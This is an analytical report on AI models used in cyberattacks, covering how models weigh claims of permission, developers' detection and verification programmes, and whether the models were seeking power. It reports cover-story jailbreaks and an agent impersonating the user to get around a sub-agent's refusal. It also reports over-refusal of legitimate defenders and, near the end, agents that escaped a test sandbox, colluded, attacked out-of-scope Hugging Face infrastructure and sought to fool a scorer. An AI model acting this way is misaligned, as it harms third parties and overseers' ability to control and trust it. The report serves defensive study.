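| The user supplies no verified proof | 99 | 7,960 | 1.2% |

Verified proof of authorization makes it about 60 times less likely that a session is hostile. Missing proof is much weaker evidence that a session is hostile, because 40 percent of honest users don't supply it either. A model that refused everyone without proof would stop 99 of the 100 hostile sessions, but it would turn away about 80 honest users for each hostile session it stopped.

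The result depends on verification. If the model accepted any document that looked like a contract, and half of the hostile users forged one, a document would lower the chance that the user is hostile only from 0.50 to 0.42 percent. Proof of control can also fail, because an intruder who has already taken over Larkfield's web server could pass a test that requires the user to change something on it. The check therefore has to come before the work starts or go through someone at Larkfield.

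*From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes having the client sign a digital grant as stronger proof of authorization. The grant names the tester, the engagement, the systems covered and the dates. The software around the model checks every action against the grant, and nothing the model reads or concludes during the session can widen the scope. The model therefore wouldn't have to decide whether the user was telling the truth about being authorized.

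### Conduct that fits a test badly

A model that has no proof of authorization may still detect requests that an honest tester would rarely make. Such requests can show that a session is probably hostile, even when few sessions are. In another invented example, 0.5 percent of sessions are hostile, and a pattern appears in 30 percent of hostile sessions and 0.1 percent of honest ones. A session with that pattern has a 60 percent chance of being hostile. A claim of permission, if it were independent of the pattern, would lower this only to 59 percent.

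The reported campaigns contain several candidates. The last column of this table is partly inference, because the developers haven't published the conversations.

| Conduct | Possible innocent explanation | Where the evidence would appear |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 attacked about 30 unrelated organizations in several countries | A large security firm has many clients | Across the group's accounts, not in a single task |
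| GTG-1002 had Claude sort stolen data by intelligence value | An exercise that imitates spies, which would be rare | In the sorting task |
| Claude created a lasting backdoor account | Some clients agree to this in a long exercise | In the task that created the account, though not whether the client had agreed |
| Claude downloaded account details and password hashes | A tester might copy a small sample to prove a flaw | In the download task |
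| GTG-2002 asked for ransom notes and plans for profiting from the data | None | In the request itself |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Thirty clients aren't many for a security firm, and such firms work for banks, manufacturers and governments. A set of targets that includes government agencies from several countries is more suspicious, because governments tend to be careful about which foreign companies they allow to attack their systems.

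The sorting of data is the best sign in the GTG-1002 case that the work was not a security test. Larkfield would pay a tester to find out whether an outsider can reach the pump designs, and would want a list of faults ranked by severity. It already knows which of its files are valuable, so ranking them by their usefulness to a foreign government would help only someone who meant to take them.

The backdoor account and the downloads are harder to interpret. *ATOBench* forbids its agents to set up persistence or copy data out in bulk, which suggests its designers regard both as outside a normal test. But Anthropic's Fable 5 post lists persistence among activities with legitimate uses in testing. The post is stricter about moving stolen data to devices outside the owner's control, which it classes as a prohibited use, although it says defenders regularly do this too.

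GTG-2002's conduct was clearly not authorized testing, because no support contract covers blackmailing the customer. Anthropic published a simulated example of the summaries that Claude Code produced during this operation. It describes the main task as a "security assessment" of a government financial institution, and the next line gives extortion as the ultimate goal. If the simulation is accurate, the same summary contained both the cover story and the evidence that it was false.

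### What one sub-agent could have seen

Anthropic's statement that GTG-1002's sub-agents lacked the wider malicious context is plausible for narrow tasks. A sub-agent told to check whether a password worked on a given server had no way to distinguish Larkfield's testers from attackers. It also had no information about the other targets, because the framework kept each organization's records separate.

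It is less plausible for the longer tasks. If one run of Claude performed all nine steps in Anthropic's example of a database extraction, its context contained most of the cues in the table. If nine sub-agents each performed one step, the one that sorted the data still had to be told what to look for. Anthropic doesn't say how the framework divided the steps in this example.

Claude also recorded its progress in files. A run given the complete file for Larkfield would have had the history of the whole break-in, but the framework may have passed on only selected parts.

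A sub-agent also depends on other parts of the system for information about how trustworthy a claim is. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested models that decide whether an agent's proposed action is safe and authorized. Each model read a note that the action was authorized, with or without a label marking this claim as unverified. Removing the label raised one model's approval of risky actions from 9 to 98 percent. Ordinary software can remove the label accidentally. When Hu had five models shorten such notes for storage, between 36 and 90 percent of the shortened notes presented the authorization as fact.

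Hu's monitors were mostly small open-weight models, and nobody has reported that GTG-1002's framework relied on this effect. But the experiment shows why dividing work among agents makes permission harder to judge, even when no one is lying. Agents relaying "the user says Larkfield has agreed" can shorten it to "Larkfield has agreed" before it reaches the agent that tries the password.

Occasionally, a model makes the false claim itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a case from internal use in which a sub-agent declined to post a code review because the request came from another agent, not the user. The main agent then started a new sub-agent and, writing as the user, told it that the user had written the review and wanted no further questions. The user had typed only "post". An automatic check blocked the command. Anthropic found this kind of workaround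 in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored, and the aim was to finish a task the user had asked for. Still, a sub-agent that asks where its permission comes from may get a false answer.

### How models respond to claims of permission

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a claim of permission makes models more willing to help. The most direct evidence that it can make them less willing comes from honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The study covered three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

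The models refused 12.2 percent of all requests. They refused 21.8 percent of those that mentioned permission or a defensive role, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. Among requests that contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0 percent of those that mentioned permission or a defensive role and 28.7 percent of those that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat claims of permission as a sign of trickery, or as confirmation that a request was sensitive.

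These rates alone don't show that the claims caused the refusals. Students may have mentioned their role mainly when they expected a refusal or had already received one. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite the requests without the claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This is better evidence, but the paper describes rewording refused requests, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try without any change. The automatic method for detecting refusals also overcounted them. In a sample that three of the researchers checked by hand, it classified 50 percent of the responses as refusals, compared with 35 percent by hand.

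The published percentages imply that about 135 of the 2,390 conversations, or 6 percent, contained a claim of permission. In the worked example above, 95 percent of honest users made one. If only 6 percent did, and 90 percent of hostile users still claimed permission, a claim would raise the chance of hostility from 0.5 to 7 percent, and a model would be right to treat it as a warning. Students with quick questions during a competition probably have less reason to explain themselves than a firm setting up an agent for a week's testing. But whether a claim is reassuring or suspicious depends on how often honest people make it, and nobody has published that figure for agentic testing.

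Newer models that act as agents have mostly made the opposite mistake. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks, five times each, for 800 runs in total. The tasks involved real websites in government, healthcare, electric power and transport, to which the researchers had added their own pages with known flaws. They wanted the models to look at the site, recognize what it was and refuse.

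Only 18 of the 800 runs went that way. Six of the eight models refused at most 5 percent of the time, and three of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, never refused. GPT-5.2 refused most often, in 62 of its 100 runs. The researchers wanted models to refuse based on evidence from the site, but GPT-5.2 hadn't examined the site before 49 of its refusals.

Jones and colleagues also tested the models on harmless practice pages that appeared to belong to real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task on these pages, although it had refused none of the tasks on real sites. The model was therefore responding to something other than the danger of the work, and its behavior can't be explained simply as too much or too little caution.

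The researchers showed each model the beginning of its own record, up to its first look at the site, and asked whether the target was a live system or a test. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said the site was live 85 percent of the time. When asked why they had gone ahead, models most often cited the permission and limits stated in the prompt. In a related set of tasks that only required examining a site and planning a test, the models cited a defensive purpose that the prompt did not mention in 69 percent of their explanations.

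The models gave these answers after the fact, and a model asked whether a site is real may notice things that it didn't consider while working. A more basic problem is that companies often pay for tests of their live websites, so recognizing a live site doesn't refute a claim of permission. Jones and colleagues wanted refusals because they propose that models should never attack systems in these four sectors, whatever the user says. The models weren't bound by that rule. They examined a sensitive target and then declined in only 18 of 800 runs, but it doesn't follow that they ignored proof of a crime in the other 782.

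The rule would have covered the government agencies on GTG-1002's target list, but not the technology companies, banks or chemical manufacturers, which would fall into a middle category where the decision depends on context. It would also stop hospitals and power companies from using these models for security tests they badly need.

Models can tell authorized from unauthorized users when the software marks the difference. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models screened job applications. When nothing in the prompt showed the user's status, the models complied with 65 percent of unauthorized requests to waive a mandatory qualification for one candidate and shortlist that person. They were much more likely to follow requests that carried a valid identifier than requests from an ordinary evaluator. Hiring is very different from hacking, but the result suggests that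 the problem lies in how software presents claims to a model as well as in the model's judgement.

Telling models to be suspicious is a less reliable remedy. Hu told the monitoring models to reject any unverified authorization. Some followed the instruction, some remained easy to persuade, and some began refusing legitimate requests.

Anthropic's tests from 2026 suggest that refusing harmful requests and doubting claims of permission are separate skills. The company gave models acting as Claude Code agents 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted but sensitive ones, such as analysing the results of a penetration test, and ran each request ten times without its additional safeguards. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 percent of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4 percent of the permitted ones, while Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6 percent and helped with 99.7 percent. Yet in a separate behavioural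 audit, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it could not verify.

A request for malware may be objectionable whoever makes it, so a model can refuse it without forming a view of the user. But a spy who poses as a security tester makes requests that would be unobjectionable if the story were true. High refusal rates on openly malicious requests are therefore weak evidence of how a model would have treated GTG-1002.

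### Three ways to get permission wrong

An attacker has deceived a model if the model uses the evidence it has and still reaches the wrong conclusion. This best describes the case of a sub-agent that saw only a password and a server address. Better judgement wouldn't have helped it much, because it couldn't see the facts that mattered. It needed either verified proof of authorization or a view of the rest of the operation.

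A model can also fail by not asking for evidence it could easily request, such as the client's name, the agreed scope or a contact at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports some progress. Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did, for example by asking what something is for before starting to make it. The card also reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but refuses more legitimate ones too.

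The answer to such a question is only another claim unless something outside the conversation can confirm it. Jones and colleagues quote a refusal in which Claude Code told a supposed Wikipedia engineer that it could not verify the user's authority. They also warn that documents are easy to forge. Still, an attacker who is questioned has to invent details, which may later conflict with what the model finds. If GTG-1002's operators had named Larkfield as their client and their next target was a foreign ministry, they would have had to invent another client.

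It is difficult for an agent that works for hours with nobody watching to ask whether its work is authorized, but GTG-1002's framework regularly stopped for a person's approval. An honest tester could have quickly answered a question about permission at one of those points. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude ever asked for evidence of a contract or, if it did, how the operators replied.

In the third failure, the model has the evidence but doesn't use it. Linder and colleagues found a clear example when they tested three leading models. The models refused to help collect users' posts from a website that tried to block automated copying, but they agreed to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, download them and erase the records of the activity. Experts rated the second request as rare among legitimate users. Honest testers have little reason to destroy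 the evidence of their work, and the models were given the whole request.

The fake competition player's exchange with Gemini may be another example. The actor first asked about a compromised system, and claimed to be in a competition only after Gemini refused. If both requests came in the same conversation, as Google's account suggests, the first was a good reason to doubt the claim. A real player might also rephrase a question after a refusal, but would be less likely to need help with phishing emails.

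Among the reported intrusions, GTG-2002 is the clearest case in which deception doesn't adequately explain the model's cooperation. The criminal didn't hide the purpose of the work, and a model that has just written a ransom note can't reasonably continue to treat the task as work for the victim's security contractor.

Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as a case in which Claude was deceived, and this is probably right for many of the sub-agents. It is more doubtful for the run in which Claude sorted a technology company's data by intelligence value. Claude had at least one strong sign that this work wasn't a defensive test, and it completed the task. Only the record of that run could show whether Claude noticed the conflict, and Anthropic hasn't published it.

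## How developers detect and block such campaigns

GTG-1002 used a cover story to get past Claude's refusals, so other safeguards had to catch the group. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains how the company prepared its Astra model for release, describes a combination of trained refusals, automatic classifiers, and efforts to detect and disrupt misuse after the fact. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a similar arrangement. Each layer can use information that the earlier ones lack.

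### From a refusal to a ban

A model can base a refusal only on its input, usually one conversation or one sub-agent's task. OpenAI tests refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. An attacker can try again after a refusal, and if every attempt had the same independent 8.5 percent chance of success, eight attempts would give about even odds of at least one success (1 − 0.915⁸ = 0.51).

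A classifier is a separate automatic check that labels requests or replies, for example as malware development. The user isn't talking to the classifier, so a cover story that works on the model may not work on the classifier. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. These classifiers can detect signs of abuse that never appear in the model's written answer. But a classifier that checks one request at a time can't determine whether Larkfield, the invented pump company, has agreed to have a password tested.

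Monitoring an account over time can turn weak signs into strong evidence. Suppose a classifier flags 0.5 percent of an honest tester's tasks and 2 percent of a hacker's (both numbers are invented). A single flag is weak evidence, but over 1,000 tasks the honest tester would collect about 5 flags and the hacker about 20. If flags are independent, sending every account with 13 or more flags to an investigator would catch about 96 percent of hackers and 0.2 percent of honest testers.

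By the same arithmetic, attackers have a reason to spread their work across accounts. If the hacker divides the 1,000 tasks among 20 accounts, each account collects about one flag and none comes near 13. GTG-1002 used a network of accounts, so monitoring each one separately would have shown only fragments of the campaign.

Monitoring can also make refusals stricter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk than from other users.

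Human investigators can connect accounts to one another and to information from outside the service. Anthropic found many accounts belonging to North Koreans who held remote jobs under false identities, first from public reporting and then through private exchanges with other investigators. In the GTG-1002 case, the investigators had so much data that they used Claude to help analyse it.

Banning an account ends its access but produces no new information. Notifying a victim can reveal more about an attack, because the victim has records that the developer lacks. If Anthropic told Larkfield about a break-in, Larkfield's staff could look for the hidden administrator account, check whether anyone had used it since, and remove it. A ban alone would leave the hidden account in place.

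### How the cases came to light

The cases that Anthropic reported in 2025 came to light in different ways and at very different stages.

| Case | How Anthropic found it | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware group, October 2024 | Automatic checks on new accounts | The group had sent no prompts |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio, an automated tool that analyses usage while protecting privacy | Claude had written malware, some of which was probably in use |
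| Vietnam campaign | Ad hoc searching by investigators | Nine months of activity |
| GTG-2002 | Apparently also ad hoc searching | Potential harm to at least 17 organizations |
| GTG-1002 | The sustained activity set off detection | A handful of break-ins |

The earliest detection relied on published research by Google and the security company Silent Push, which had linked the internet addresses and domains the group used to North Korea. Anthropic automatically banned two of the North Korean group's four new accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. This kept the group from using Claude but didn't stop its campaign, which outside researchers say has compromised more than 140 victims.

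Such a check works only if the developer can match a new account to a known group. GTG-1002 reportedly overlapped with earlier Chinese hackers, but the developer evidently didn't ban the group for this when it signed up.

The Vietnam campaign probably lasted so long because its user only asked the model for advice. The requests resembled a security professional's and came at a human pace. Automation saved GTG-1002's operators a lot of labour, but the speed of the requests also made the operators conspicuous.

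Anthropic detected GTG-1002's campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for ten days. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't compare the time to detection with the nine months in the Vietnam case. During the investigation, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Banning accounts one at a time limits the damage sooner, but it also warns the attackers while some of their accounts still work. Anthropic doesn't report whether the group broke into anything else in that period.

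Even quick detection can come too late. Samples of the Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, within two hours of Claude writing the code, so an investigation that takes days could not have prevented this.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic added safeguards after each case. After GTG-2002, it began building a classifier to detect that kind of extortion campaign, and it set up new detection systems based on the Vietnam case. It announced both in August 2025, weeks before it detected GTG-1002, and hasn't said whether either helped with that detection.

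After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It also started developing ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts, which monitoring accounts one by one can miss.

By June 2026, the company was developing signals based on how a model works as well as what it produces. Guru and colleagues list three such patterns: a model carries out many steps by itself, chooses where in a network to go next, and uses attack tools through MCP or similar connections. At Larkfield, the signal might be a model that finds the database password on the web server, logs in to the database and moves on to the file server, all within minutes.

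These signals fit GTG-1002 well, but a security firm that uses Claude to test Larkfield with permission would set them off too.

Anthropic also began to block some requests as they arrive. Guru and colleagues report that automatic safeguards on the company's most capable models stop prohibited work such as developing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. Of the changes, only this one could have prevented the two-hour malware, because the user would never have received the code. It could also have interrupted GTG-1002's database thefts if the safeguards had recognized a download split into small tasks.

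OpenAI added a monitor for Astra that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It is meant mainly for cases where the model itself does something nobody authorized. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing, which offers little protection if the user is the attacker. If the task came through OpenAI's programming interface, it simply stops. A custom framework like GTG-1002's would probably use such an interface.

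### Access for verified defenders

Blocking hacking requests also blocks penetration testers, and a user's claim to have permission is weak evidence that they are a tester rather than a spy. All three companies have therefore set up programmes that give defenders more access once they have proved who they are.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and is only for organizations, with at most 75 people in each. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and allows 25 people. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier together with the US government. In every tier, Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious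 purpose.

Applicants must prove their identity with government documents or a business registration. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A company's own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. By default, Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse. A firm hired by Larkfield would need further approval, because the tiers alone cover only work on a member's own systems and independent searches for software flaws.

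OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Under OpenAI's terms, members of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from several general models, but not from Astra. Daybreak Red adds Astra and models specialized for hacking, and only organizations can apply. Individuals who want Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key to log in. Members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, but they may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that OpenAI has approved about 2,000 organizations and workspaces. It also describes Red as having "almost no safeguards", but according to OpenAI's terms, some safeguards and refusals remain.

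Google's Fairwind Program is narrower. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced it in September with more than 650 partners, who get a specialized model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and a tool for finding and repairing flaws in code. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* presents this as a head start for governments, hospitals, telecommunications companies and other important defenders.

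| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Organizations; individuals in the lowest tier | Organizations; individuals in the lower tier | Governments, selected cloud customers and security partners |
| What they get | Fewer blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Fewer refusals; specialized models in the upper tier | A specialized model for finding and fixing flaws |
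| Main conditions | Identity checks, login security, proof of testing work for the upper tiers | Identity checks, a hardware key for individuals, stricter review for the upper tier | Use by internal security staff only, multi-factor authentication |

Programmes like these would have made GTG-1002's cover story much harder to maintain. The operators would have needed a registered business and a record of real testing work, whereas in 2025 they only had to claim they were testers. But the programmes mainly verify people and companies, not whether they have permission to test a particular target. Anthropic asks the testing team to confirm that it is authorized, and its terms describe no check with the owner of each system. A state could also set up a front company or recruit someone at a genuine security firm. Anthropic reports that one of the Chinese-speaking students behind GTG-10007 had interned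 at such a firm.

Verified access also becomes a target for theft. According to Anthropic, some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. The Russian-speaking criminal GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed.

### The cost to honest users

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. A few weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warns that the checks may interrupt long-running agents and even work with no obvious connection to security. It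 gives no rate for such errors, so it is hard to judge whether the protection justifies the disruption.

Verification reduces these problems, but Anthropic tells approved members to still expect some mistaken blocks. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions are taking longer because of high demand. If Larkfield discovered a break-in on a Friday and Claude refused to analyse the malware, two days would be a long wait. Larkfield could still use the ordinary models to review its code and sort security alerts.

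The burden is greatest for small firms and people who work alone. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Independent testers can't get it.

Some security teams have other tools, such as AI models specialized for security. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, entered an AI system called CAI, which ran mainly on one such model, alias1, in a 48-hour industrial security competition with more than 1,000 teams. The exercises were legitimate security work, including analysing malicious programs and recorded network traffic. CAI led for an hour, solved 32 of 34 challenges and finished sixth, although its team stopped it halfway through.

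The researchers had an interest in a good result because they work for Alias Robotics, which built CAI, a rival to general tools such as Claude Code. People also fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave occasional hints. Still, the result suggests that strict refusals could push honest users towards specialized tools. If attackers can get the same tools, refusals by Claude or ChatGPT provide less protection than they seem to.

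### Stolen accounts and open-weight models

An attacker who steals a customer's access to a model also benefits from that customer's reputation. A company connects its software to a model with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can send requests at the company's expense. The French-speaking activist GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with the rightful owners' traffic. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic says the attackers in these cases took the keys from customers and did not break into Anthropic's systems.

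Stolen access weakens some defenses more than others. Refusals and request classifiers still work because they depend on what the user asks for. Monitoring becomes harder when a hacker's requests are mixed with a legitimate company's, though a sudden change in what the company asks for could be a warning sign. Identity checks fail because the hacker isn't the person who passed them. Revoking the stolen key also interrupts the victim's service.

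Anthropic's verification programme partly addresses this by requiring members to replace their keys at least every seven days. A member's key would have stopped working long before the three weeks were up. But a thief who is still inside the company's systems can steal the next key too. From 15 December 2026, even the basic tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Stolen keys also supply a black market. Unauthorized resellers offer cheap access to Claude and switch to another stolen key or login when one runs out, so a ban may remove one of the seller's accounts but barely disrupt the attacker. Anthropic describes one reseller, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group called GTG-50021, that secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

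Attackers can run open-weight models offline, which leaves the model's own refusals as the only layer of defense. Those refusals may offer little protection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) discusses a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

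In a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. It did worse at writing exploits. In 41 tests based on recent flaws in a browser component, it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so in about 20. The assessors had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have achieved less with those models.

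The simulated network seems to be the one on which Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in British tests published in April 2026. Opus 4.6 is newer than any model GTG-1002 could have used. If the two tests were comparable, within a year of the 2025 campaign anyone could download a model about as good at this kind of intrusion as the models Anthropic had been able to monitor.

### No hacking found on Fable or Mythos

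In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. The only misuse case involving either model was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission.

The safeguards appear to have worked. Anthropic says they greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful hacking work, and GTG-50020's failed search for an unreleased model shows that at least one criminal wanted something better than the public versions.

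Attackers also had less opportunity to use Fable and Mythos. In early June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before offering it to the wider public. Later that month, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, an American export-control order led the company to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Many attackers may not have needed them, since the Russian group GTG-20006 carried out its thefts with Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models.

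Anthropic may also have missed some campaigns. A spy who passed as a security tester and worked slowly would leave few of the signs that exposed GTG-1002, and the Vietnam campaign went unnoticed for nine months.

Even if the safeguards on Fable and Mythos worked perfectly, they may only have moved attackers to other models. Some Opus and Sonnet models also had blocking safeguards, because the verification programme already covered them before October. Anthropic doesn't say which versions the attackers used, so its report doesn't show whether they got past those safeguards or chose older models without them. The number of malicious requests blocked on Fable and Mythos would be more informative. A high number would mean that attackers had tried these models and failed, while a low one would suggest that they had mostly stayed away or gone unnoticed.

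## Whether the model was seeking power

During GTG-1002's campaign, Claude collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and created a hidden account through which the group could return. These actions fit the definition of power-seeking behaviour, but they don't show that Claude had a goal of gaining power. A goal here means an outcome that a model's actions consistently work towards, whether or not the model experiences anything.

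### Three reasons to create a backdoor account

Suppose Claude is told to copy the pump designs from Larkfield, the invented company, and creates a hidden administrator account while doing so. The operators may have told it to secure a way back in. In that case, creating the account was part of its assigned task, and the operators gain the power that the account gives.

Perhaps the operators asked only for the designs, and Claude created the account in case the stolen password stopped working before it finished. That would be overreach, in which a model goes beyond its assignment in order to complete it.

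If Claude were seeking power independently, it would use the account for its own ends. It might leave the account out of its report to the operators and use it after the job for something nobody had asked for.

The same command could create the account in all these cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what the instructions were, how the account was later used and what reports the operators received.

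| | Assigned access | Overreach | Independent power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval points | The model waits | The model may go around an approval that blocks the task | The model may wait if it expects someone to be watching |
| Access gained | Matches the instructions | Exceeds them but helps with the task | Includes access the task has no use for |
| Passwords and accounts | Go to the operator | Usually go to the operator, though the model may hide a shortcut | Some stay hidden from the operator |
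| After the task | Use stops | Use stops, though accounts may remain | Use may continue |

If a model set up hidden access that was of no use in its task, that would be strong evidence that it was seeking power independently. The absence of such access is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a model with its own goals might have nothing to gain from disobeying in a particular job.

### What the GTG-1002 report supports

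Anthropic describes Claude seeking access on its operators' instructions throughout the campaign. The operators chose the target organizations and told Claude to find internal services and search databases for valuable material. In the campaigns Anthropic reported in September 2026, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI took. The Russian group GTG-20006 also used AI to automatically register its own devices in victims' account systems so that it would keep its access.

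The backdoor account in Anthropic's database example is harder to classify. It appears in a list of Claude's "autonomous actions", but that means only that no person stepped in while Claude was acting, so the operators could have asked for the account beforehand. Anthropic also names persistence as one of the attack framework's phases, which suggests that the group had made lasting access part of the job. The most likely explanation is therefore that Claude was told to secure that access. It's still possible that Claude went beyond its instructions, because Anthropic hasn't published the one that came before the account.

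Claude stopped at approval points, but this is weaker evidence of obedience than it seems. If the group's orchestration software sent Claude no further task until an operator approved, Claude had no opportunity to continue without permission. Approval points that Claude could have ignored would be a better test, but Anthropic doesn't say whether there were any.

Anthropic also does not report that Claude kept anything from the operators. Claude's written records listed the passwords and data it had collected. Its known errors included claiming passwords that didn't work, whereas a model hoarding access would leave out passwords that did. The operators would have had trouble noticing such an omission, but Anthropic could check for one by comparing the raw results Claude received with the records it wrote. Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

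The report contains no case of independent power-seeking. It includes no transcripts, so readers can't tell whether Claude overreached. It also doesn't mention anyone looking for either behavior.

### The case for an obedient tool

On one reading, GTG-1002 is a case of people misusing an obedient tool, and it reveals nothing about the tool's goals. People chose the victims, wanted the data and received it. A model with no aims beyond its instructions would have done this work, but so would a model with hidden aims if refusing brought it no advantage, which means the model's compliance doesn't favour either explanation.

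This argument is sound as it applies to independent power-seeking. The campaign would show that Claude wants power only if Claude did something that the operators' wishes don't explain, and nothing published so far shows that it did.

It is less accurate to call the model "obedient", because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work and the operators had to pose as security testers to get its help. An ordinary tool such as a network scanner works without a cover story, whereas Claude's cooperation depended at least partly on how it interpreted the situation. The campaign is therefore evidence about how the model decides whom to help and how much proof it requires, even if it is not evidence about hidden goals.

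### The case that goals are beside the point

The other reading of the same facts is that a model that takes control of networks based on a claim it hasn't verified is dangerous whatever its goals, because a mistaken belief or a malicious superior is enough to make it harm innocent people.

The premise that Claude accepted an unverified claim of permission holds up. Anthropic reports no proof of permission and no attempt by Claude to obtain any. A defender of the model could reply that human testers also rely on what their managers tell them, and few phone the client to check. But a person who doubts what they were told can stop, ask a colleague or read the contract. Every copy of a model also shares its poor judgement, so a story that works once may work in thousands of sessions.

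In GTG-1002, the model's mistaken belief came from a lie, so that case alone can't show that an honest mistake would have the same effect. Evaluations from 2026 provide evidence that it would.

The step about a malicious superior is harder to test. GTG-1002's operators were malicious, but they only pretended to have authority. Suppose Larkfield's head of IT really does authorize a security test, then uses the hidden administrator account to read the directors' email. Every check would confirm that the tester had permission. To refuse, the model would have to recognize that someone with real authority was misusing that authority, and none of the cases here tests that.

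The phrase "whatever its goals" is also slightly too strong. Goals may not decide whether such a model is dangerous, but they affect how dangerous it is and how to stop it. Anthropic could end Claude's part in the campaign by banning the group's accounts, because Claude acted only when the group sent it work. A model that sought power for itself might do so while working for any customer, and then there would be no attacker's account to ban.

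The two readings are compatible. The campaign can be misuse that reveals no hidden goals and still show that a model will give a stranger control of someone else's network.

### Hugging Face: agents that knew they were out of bounds

In July 2026, agents running two OpenAI models broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during a test, although no spy had deceived them. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work (OpenAI, 2026). Each agent was supposed to attack one target program through one specified flaw, in an environment without direct internet access. Agents found a way out of that environment. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to the news site The Decoder.

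METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents thought they were doing. METR evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

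The agents recognized that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. Of these, 97 showed interest in the software that scored the test, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. Agents had already worked out how to produce the secret text they had to submit. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting it the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed without touching Hugging Face.

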